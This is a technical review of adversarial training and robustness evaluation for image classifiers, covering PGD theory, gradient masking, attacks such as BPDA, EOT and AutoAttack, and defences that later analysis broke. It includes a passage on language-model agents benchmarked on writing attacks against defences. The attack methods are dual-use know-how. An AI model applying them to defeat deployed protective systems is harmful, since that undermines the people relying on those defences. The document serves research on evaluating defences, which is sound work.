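Suppose a network has one weight w, the attacker chooses one change d between −8 and 8, and the loss is wd − d²/2. When w = 2, the attacker's best change is d = 2, which gives a loss of 2. If w rises to 2.1 and the attacker keeps d = 2, the loss is 2.2. Switching to the new best change, d = 2.1, raises it only to 2.205. The change in the weight accounts for 0.2 of the increase, and the attacker's adjustment for 0.005. If w rises by 0.01 instead, the figures are 0.02 and 0.00005. The adjustment's share of the increase shrinks with the step because the loss is flat at its peak, where a small change in d has almost no effect.

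In general, write φ(θ) for the highest loss over all changes in S. If S is closed and bounded, the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with θ and δ, and a single change δ* gives the highest loss, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

One can therefore lower the worst-case loss by finding the worst image and taking an ordinary training step on it. Real networks violate these conditions in several ways.

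Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. The loss has a kink wherever a unit switches between the two, so its gradient can jump there. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks have zero volume, so training will practically never land on one.

A more serious problem is that PGD finds only an approximate maximiser. In the example with w = 2, an attack that stops at d = 1 gives a gradient of 1 instead of 2, which has the right sign but is too small. An attack that stops at d = −1 gives a gradient of −1, so the update would increase both w and the worst-case loss. Maini and colleagues point out that for this reason the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor inner solution can make the weight update misleading. Mądry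 and colleagues had already raised the problem. They argued that a local peak is the highest point of some smaller region, and that the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. The update then lowers the loss at the adversarial image PGD found, but the argument does not cover higher peaks elsewhere in the ball.

Mądry and colleagues overlooked the requirement of a single worst change in the original paper when they derived a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, even if several changes tie for the highest loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of slides by their co-author Cevher, uses the loss wd, with d between −1 and 1. At w = 0 every d gives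 a loss of zero, so an attacker may pick d = 1, where the gradient is 1 and the update lowers w. But the worst-case loss is |w|, which rises in both directions from 0, so the update raises it. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, which does not follow at a kink.

With more weights, a training step can raise the worst-case loss even when a different step would lower it. Suppose two adversarial versions of an image have equal loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) with respect to two weights. A training step on the first version that moves the weights by (−0.2, −0.1) lowers that version's loss by 0.5 but raises the other's by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises. Moving the weights by (0, −0.1) would have lowered both losses by 0.1.

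Exact ties are presumably rare, but near-ties cause the same problem for steps of ordinary size, and Mądry's 100,000 restarts found many local maxima that were far apart and had almost equal loss. That experiment supported PGD as an attack, but it also casts doubt on the theory behind training with PGD.

PGD training works better in practice than the theory can justify. The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during Mądry's training runs. Latorre and colleagues built an alternative update from a correct reading of the theorem. They report that on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than PGD early in training, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. PGD training performed better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which most researchers use, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

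### Results on CIFAR-10 and the effect of network size

Besides the wide residual network, which has ten times as many filters in most layers, Mądry and colleagues trained a standard one, which they call simple. Accuracies are in percent, with attacks at ε = 8:

| Network | Training images | Natural | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
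| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Simple | PGD examples | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

PGD training made the wide network far more robust but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs by 7.9 points, so it made 2.6 times as many mistakes on them. The simple network lost 13.3 points.

On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised its natural accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under PGD-20 by only 2.1. The share of correctly classified images that remained correctly classified under PGD-20 fell slightly, from 55% to 52%. The extra capacity therefore mostly reduced the loss of natural accuracy that came with adversarial training.

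They also tested attackers who cannot access the weights and instead train their own network, attack it, and submit the resulting images. PGD-7 examples from an independently trained copy of the wide PGD-trained network reduced the original network's accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for the white-box attack. Examples from a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%, barely below its natural accuracy. Such examples reduced accuracy to zero when the target also had ordinary training.

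The effect of network size was clearer on MNIST. Mądry's group started with a convolutional network that had 2 filters in one layer and 4 in the next, and kept doubling its size. Small networks learned to recognise the digits when trained on unaltered images, but when trained on PGD examples they learned to give the same answer for every image. Larger networks reached a lower loss on adversarial images.

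They explained this geometrically. A straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the boxes of allowed changes around some of them. A boundary that avoids every box has to bend more, and a small network may be unable to represent it. Limited network capacity may also be why Kurakin's group failed on ImageNet, as that group suspected.

The robust MNIST network had learned to threshold its input. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer rescaled the image and set every pixel below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is higher than ε, an attacker cannot raise a black pixel above it. Thresholding alone was not enough, because when the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image. Thresholding suits digits that are almost entirely black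 or white, but the colour values in photographs are spread over the whole range. That probably helps to explain why accuracy under the strongest attacks was 89% on MNIST with ε at 30% of the range, but 46% on CIFAR-10 with ε at 3%.

### Why FGSM examples were not enough

Training on FGSM examples needs only one attack step, but it protected neither the wide network nor the simple one against PGD. The simple network correctly classified 87.4% of unaltered images, 90.9% under FGSM and none under PGD-7. Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to label leaking.

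Kurakin and colleagues had defined an image's label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial version of the image made using the true label but misclassifies one made without it. They re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed these cases because the classifier's errors on adversarial images far outnumbered them. Kurakin and colleagues recommended that attackers replace the true label with the class the network predicts as most likely.

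Label leaking cannot explain the whole failure, though, because Kurakin's ImageNet network learned from one-step examples made without the true label and still failed against the iterative attack. Wang and Zhang describe gradient masking as a more general and severe problem than label leaking. In gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients don't lead the attack to them. Later one-step methods try to prevent gradient masking with random starts and other measures.

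FGSM is a better substitute for PGD when the budget is small, because the loss is then often close to linear across the ball. Mądry's group found that the two attacks produce similar images in that case. With larger budgets, testing only with FGSM can give absurd results. The group cites a report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale, even though an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

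### The cost of the attack steps

An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass, and a k-step attack adds k of each. By that count, training with ten steps takes 11 times as much compute as ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give a factor of 9 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, because they count arithmetic operations and use a different loss.

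Their unit is one forward pass. An ordinary backward pass costs about two units, one for the gradient with respect to the weights and one for the gradient that travels back through the layers. PGD does not need the weight gradient, so each of its steps costs two units instead of three. The same prices give the cost of PGD-AT:

| Part of one update | Ordinary training | PGD-AT, 10 steps | TRADES, 10 steps |
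|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass on unaltered images for the attack | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PGD steps | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 23 | 27 |
| Relative to ordinary training | 1 | 7.7 | 9 |

TRADES compares the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered images, which doubles the computation needed for the loss and its gradient. Bartoldson and colleagues note that reusing an earlier output would save one of the 27 units. PGD-AT with k steps takes 2k + 3 units, so Mądry's seven steps take 17 units, 5.7 times as much as ordinary training. A program that needlessly computes the weight gradient at every attack step uses 3k + 3 units, which for ten steps is again 11 times as much as ordinary training.

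Deng and colleagues observe that the number of attack steps multiplies the number of weight updates, so training is affordable only if a few steps are enough. Wang and Zhang tested how few would do on CIFAR-10. They compared Mądry's setting, seven steps of size 2, with two steps of size 8, both with ε = 8 and random starts. Two steps of 8 can just cross the allowed interval of 16 levels, but they search it much more coarsely. Accuracies are in percent:

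| Attack in training | Natural | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps of 2 | 88.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 47.2 |
| 2 steps of 8 | 88.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 46.7 | 46.2 |

The five extra steps raised accuracy under PGD-100 by one percentage point, but each update required about 2.4 times as much computation. With 10,000 test images, a one-point difference between two networks is not much larger than the variation expected by chance. Wang and Zhang concluded that training against a stronger attack does not necessarily make a network more robust.

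Their comparison used only FGSM and PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which can hide a difference in robustness. Pang and colleagues tested a method that weakens the training attack by stopping it early. In one version, a ResNet-18's natural accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.5%. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points under PGD-10, from 53.6% to 52.7%, but by 1.9 points under AutoAttack, from 48.5% to 46.6%. A weaker training attack may therefore reduce robustness more than a PGD test shows.

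## 2018 to 2020: defences that PGD failed to break

PGD may fail to fool a network because the network resists every change within the budget, or because its gradients send the search in useless directions. Accuracy under PGD is high in both cases. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and names misleading gradients as the most common reason for wrong claims of robustness.

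### How gradients mislead an attack

Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives the image. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96, so a tiny change to a value of 100 has no effect on the loss and the gradient is zero. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it never leaves its starting point. Yet an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise the value from 100 to 105, which rounds to 112. The network's input then changes by 16 levels, twice the budget.

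Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which the design of a defence can cause gradient masking:

- Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding that have no useful derivative, or from numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network at random on each use. The gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
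- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a network many times in a loop. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the passes, and a long product can shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

A network with none of these features can still learn to mask its gradients. Its loss surface may have so many small peaks inside each ball that PGD stops at a low one.

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients. Each is a result that a properly working attack should not produce:

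| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can correct its course, so it is probably stuck at a poor local peak |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses | Useful gradients should beat blind search |
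| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | The larger ball contains the smaller one |
| An unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero | The attacker could replace the image with one of another class |

They warned that these signs may not reveal every case.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. None had a mathematical proof of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within each paper's threat model. The two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were Mądry's PGD training and a related form of adversarial training.

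The accuracies below, in percent, are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Defence | Original claim | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. Gradient descent cannot work directly on such digits, so the designers wrote their own iterative attack and trained networks against it. Their results already contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples from a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%.

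Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the unchanged defence, but computes the gradient with a smooth stand-in for the step that has no useful gradient. For digit k of an l-level thermometer, the stand-in was min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which rises gradually above the threshold instead of jumping. If a defence only cleans up the image, so that its output stays close to its input, the stand-in can be the identity function. In the rounding example, the attacker would compute the gradient at 96 and apply it to the value of 100.

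The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Using the stand-in in the forward pass too worked much worse or not at all, presumably because the attacker was then optimising against a different classifier.

BPDA also broke PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. PixelDefend's designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoids both problems because it does not differentiate through the generative model.

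For random defences, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws before each step:

g = (1/k) Σ_j ∇ₓL(f_j(x), y)

where f_j is the classifier under the j-th random draw. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation (EOT). Independent errors partly cancel, so ten draws make the typical error about three times smaller. They used ten draws against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in every layer and which its designers had tested with only a single gradient step. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 0%. It stayed below 10% even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

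### Logit pairing and the settings of PGD

PGD also fails against some defences with smooth, deterministic networks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a penalty to the training loss that pulls the logits of an image and its adversarial version together. They reported that adversarial logit pairing (ALP) raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Two variants take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing (CLP) applies the penalty to pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing (LSQ) penalises large logits.

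Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested these methods with different PGD settings. They used a budget of 16 levels, twice the usual one, and 1,000 test images per dataset. Accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset | Training | Natural | 10 steps of 2 | 400 steps of 4 | 400 steps of 4, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLP | 73.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
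| CIFAR-10 | LSQ | 81.7 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALP | 71.5 | 23.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD examples | 65.7 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CLP | 48.5 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LSQ | 49.4 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ALP, fine-tuned from ImageNet | 72.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD examples | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared to beat PGD training by 11 points under a ten-step PGD attack, but it was 5 points worse under the strongest attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the ALP network released by Kannan's group lost almost all of its apparent robustness under stronger attacks, while the PGD-trained network kept nearly two thirds of its own. The accuracies on the two datasets are not comparable, because the Tiny ImageNet attacks had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder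 than causing any error.

The ten-step attack was too short for every network, because ten steps of 2 can change a pixel by at most 20 levels, while a budget of 16 allows a 32-level interval.

Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST results show the effect of longer attacks separately from that of restarts. An attack with 40 small steps left the LSQ network with 70.6% accuracy. An attack with 200 much larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts of that attack reduced it to 5.0%. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under the same three attacks was 95.2%, 92.7% and 88.0%.

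For some digits, PGD reached a high loss on the CLP network from only a few starting points. On the networks that Mądry's group tested, every starting point had led to a similar loss. Their conjecture about first-order attacks therefore cannot hold for every network if PGD means a single run with default settings.

ALP may provide some real robustness. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best network trained on PGD examples without pairing. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from robustness or just a rougher loss surface.

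### Guidelines for testing a defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives guidelines based on failures like these. Its central recommendation is to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against that defence with full knowledge of how it works. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because their designers tuned them on earlier defences.

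The guidelines include a checklist, from which these items bear most directly on PGD:

- Double the number of steps and check that the attack does not become more successful. Try other step sizes and random starts.
- Plot accuracy against the budget, and extend the plot until every attack succeeds.
- Try an attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the predicted label. Very few images should withstand the gradient-based attack but fail under these.
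- Attack a similar network and transfer the resulting images to the defended one.
- Use attacks that differ from each other and from the one used in training. The basic iterative method and PGD are so alike that running both adds little.
- Release the code and the trained network so that others can attack them.

In Mosbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, beat ten-step PGD on both the LSQ network (13.6% accuracy against 27.0%) and the PGD-trained network (11.8% against 16.0%). With 400 steps, PGD beat SPSA on both. A stronger result for SPSA can look like gradient masking, but the comparison is informative only once PGD has converged.

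Carlini and colleagues described their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. An ineffective defence could pass every item, and Mądry's PGD training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Almost no defence papers reported adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they selected from recent conferences, using only known techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

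One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the largest outputs, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the logits change abruptly. Its claimed CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255 were 13.1% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect logit as they moved the image in a random direction. Over changes of less than 0.1% of the input range, the gap repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level. The gradient measures only the slope of the flat stretch where the image lies,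 so it gives no information about the jumps, which cause almost all of the change.

Their final attack estimated the average slope over a wider area. At each step it sampled 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, enough to smooth out the jumps. After 100 steps, or about two million samples per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The only black-box attacks in the original evaluation transferred images from a separately trained copy. Such attacks are often weak because two networks with the same architecture can learn quite different internal features.

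PGD can fail even with good gradients if it optimises the wrong objective. *The Odds are Odd*, another of the thirteen, rejects an image if adding noise shifts its logits unusually far. Ordinary PGD maximises the loss, which produces images that the classifier puts in the wrong class with abnormally high confidence, and the detector catches them. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and used PGD to match its logits. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images, although *The Odds are Odd* had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

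### A repeat in 2024

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence from 2024, combines several of these obstacles. It feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes class scores from several layers, and merges them with an operation called CrossMax, which normalises the scores and keeps the third-highest for each class. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the official code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. Each row from the fourth onwards adds to the attack above it, and accuracies are in percent:

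| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Images optimised on a version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more random draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Removing CrossMax from the network used to generate the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, even though the resulting images were tested on the full defence. CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find by following the gradient. The final accuracies are uncertain by several points because they come from only 100 images, but this uncertainty is much smaller than the 50-point fall in accuracy.

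The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug. Its code ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's limit from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the total change reached ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. For the corrected results, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images to disk and tested them against the original defence in a separate program.

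### Attempts to automate adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could devise such attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and must produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its natural accuracy. The agents together broke 87% of the simplified defences from a teaching course but only 37% of the real research implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones.

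In the preprint, Carlini and colleagues ran the best agent then available on 51 real implementations and recorded where it got stuck. It ran 31 of them correctly, obtained gradients for 22, completed a one-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. Most failures therefore happened before the search for adversarial examples began, because the code was difficult to work with. The agent never found a remedy when gradients existed but pointed in useless directions. These results come from models available by mid-2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

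A more limited form of automation checks for gradient masking before running attacks that need more compute. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that such a check was right for 92% of the CIFAR-10 configurations it flagged.

### Why PGD training survived

Athalye and colleagues also attacked Mądry's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and measured an accuracy of 47%, close to the 45.8% that Mądry's group had reported. Six years later, Zhang and colleagues still described adversarial training as the notable exception among defences that rest on experiments instead of proofs.

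PGD training changes only a network's weights. It adds no rounding, random noise or repeated passes, so an attacker can compute exact gradients without BPDA or EOT. Mądry's group had also tested their network with strong attacks and claimed no more than those attacks supported. Their results could have revealed some of the warning signs, but showed none. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, and white-box attacks lowered it more than images transferred from other networks did.

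Training on PGD examples probably discourages gradient masking. A network trained on FGSM examples can reach a low loss by making a single gradient misleading. PGD starts from random points and computes a new gradient at every step, so the network would have to make many gradients misleading, which is presumably harder than learning to classify the altered images correctly.

Adversarial training protects a network only if the attack used in training can find adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All both made those examples harder to find. Adversarially trained networks had 30% accuracy under attack with thermometer encoding and 0.16% with k-Winners-Take-All, both lower than adversarial training achieves on its own.

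## From 2020: AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Adaptive attacks take expert work to design for each new defence, and defences tested with different attacks are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a test that anyone can run without choosing any settings. It combines four attacks, two of which are improved versions of PGD. They presented it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

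### Why PGD overestimates robustness

PGD uses a fixed step size, although the best size differs between networks. It does not adjust to the number of steps remaining or to whether recent steps have raised the loss. When Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps with several step sizes, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and using such small steps did not give better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

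The cross-entropy loss causes a separate problem. Its gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

For the photograph of a cat with logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship, the weights are −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the network's answer for any image, but the probability of dog falls to e^−1000. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero and the probability of cat to exactly 1. All three weights are then zero, so PGD has no sign to follow, which is gradient masking caused only by the scale of the logits.

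A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) shows how large the resulting error can be. Its accuracy is 81.30% on natural images and 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss with a budget of 0.031, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. Atzmon and colleagues were not misled, since they reported 43.17%. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero at the logits' original scale. Dividing the logits by constants of up to 1,000 was enough for ordinary PGD to give a much more accurate estimate.

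### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size during the run, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps. With an ℓ∞ budget ε, it works as follows:

1. First step. Take a signed gradient step of size 2ε, which is 16 levels at the usual budget, and project the result onto the allowed set.
2. Later steps. Find the point z that an ordinary PGD step would reach. Move three quarters of the way from the current image to z, add a quarter of the previous move, and project again.
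3. Record. Keep the image with the highest loss so far.
4. Checkpoints. At certain steps, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not risen since then.
5. Restart. After halving the step size, continue from the best image found so far.

Line 2 uses momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one:

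xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + 0.75(zᵗ⁺¹ − xᵗ) + 0.25(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹))

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is shorter than the previous one by 3% of the total steps, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores the ball with large steps for a long time, then refines its best result with smaller ones. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step shrinks from 16 levels to one sixteenth of a level.

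In the earlier two-value PGD example, the loss is highest at (5, 8), where it is 1.80. Auto-PGD first moves from (0, 0) to (8, 8), where the loss is 1.44. The gradient for the first value is now negative, so an ordinary step of 16 would lead to (−8, 8). Momentum changes this to (−2, 8), where the loss is −0.16. The third step reaches (3, 8), with a loss of 1.64. The attack then keeps crossing back and forth over the peak, and only about one step in three raises the loss, so at the first checkpoint it halves the step size and returns to (3, 8).

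Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's group and the TRADES paper. They gave PGD the same momentum as Auto-PGD and tried it with seven fixed step sizes. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because it explored for longer.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

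The C&W loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, avoids vanishing probabilities. However, it grows with the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle cause numerical problems for this loss too.

A network's answer stays the same if one adds a constant to all its logits or multiplies them all by a positive number. Croce and Hein built a loss with the same two properties. The gap between two logits does not depend on an added constant, and dividing one gap by another cancels the scale. Dividing the C&W gap by the gap between the two largest logits would be useless, because the result would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and have no gradient. They therefore divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

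DLR(z, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) is the largest logit and z_(3) the third-largest. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one. For the photograph of the cat, the three losses are:

| Logits for cat, dog, ship | Cross-entropy | C&W | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −1 | 0.35 | −1 | −1/3 |
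| 20, 10, −10 | 0.00005 | −10 | −1/3 |
| 1, 2, −1 | 1.35 | 1 | 1/3 |

Multiplying the logits by ten leaves DLR at −(20 − 10)/(20 + 10) = −1/3, while the cross-entropy loss almost disappears.

A targeted version pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR(z, y, t) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator includes the fourth-largest logit because the target may be the class ranked third. In that case, the original denominator would make the loss −1 whatever the attacker did.

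Croce and Hein ran PGD and Auto-PGD with each loss on 43 networks that their designers had trained for ℓ∞ robustness. All attacks had 100 steps and five restarts. The average robust accuracies, in percent, were:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | C&W | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

Choosing step sizes automatically lowered average robust accuracy by one to two points, while replacing cross-entropy with DLR in Auto-PGD lowered it by 5.5, so the loss mattered more than the step size. DLR and C&W gave similar averages, but C&W had worse failures. On one network it overestimated robust accuracy by 21 points relative to DLR, while its estimate was never more than 5 points below DLR's.

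PGD with a fixed step size still beat Auto-PGD on some networks, mostly where the best step size was very large (2ε). Croce and Hein suspected that these defences distort the loss surface so badly that huge, almost random jumps work better than following the gradient.

### Four attacks and the worst case for each image

AutoAttack runs two versions of Auto-PGD and two older attacks that search differently. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the forward and backward passes that each one needs for an image that withstands it:

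| Attack | Search | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 100 steps away from the correct class | 200 |
| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 random trials without gradients | 5,000 |

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than searching for the highest loss inside a fixed ball. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is within the budget. Square Attack randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. It uses only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients cannot affect it.

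The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks because these lowered accuracy further than untargeted ones in almost every test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Untargeted FAB also needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory when there are many classes.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the accuracy it reports is never higher than under the best single attack. An image that withstands all four attacks takes 9,727 passes through the network, compared with 40 for PGD-20. On Atzmon's network, FAB alone reduced accuracy to 40.73%, and the other three attacks broke 51 more of the 10,000 test images, lowering it to 40.22%.

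### The re-test of 49 networks

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, 43 built for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2 robustness. They used the original networks where possible and retrained others with the published code. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

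The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent. Besides the networks by Mądry's and Atzmon's groups, it includes one by Qin and colleagues, who trained theirs so that the loss is nearly linear around each image, and one from Wang and Zhang's *Bilateral Adversarial Training*. The network by Xiao and colleagues uses k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that masks gradients on purpose. Pang and colleagues trained theirs with a different loss in place of the usual softmax loss, and without adversarial training.

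| Network | Natural | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 86.28 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 | 52.81 |
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
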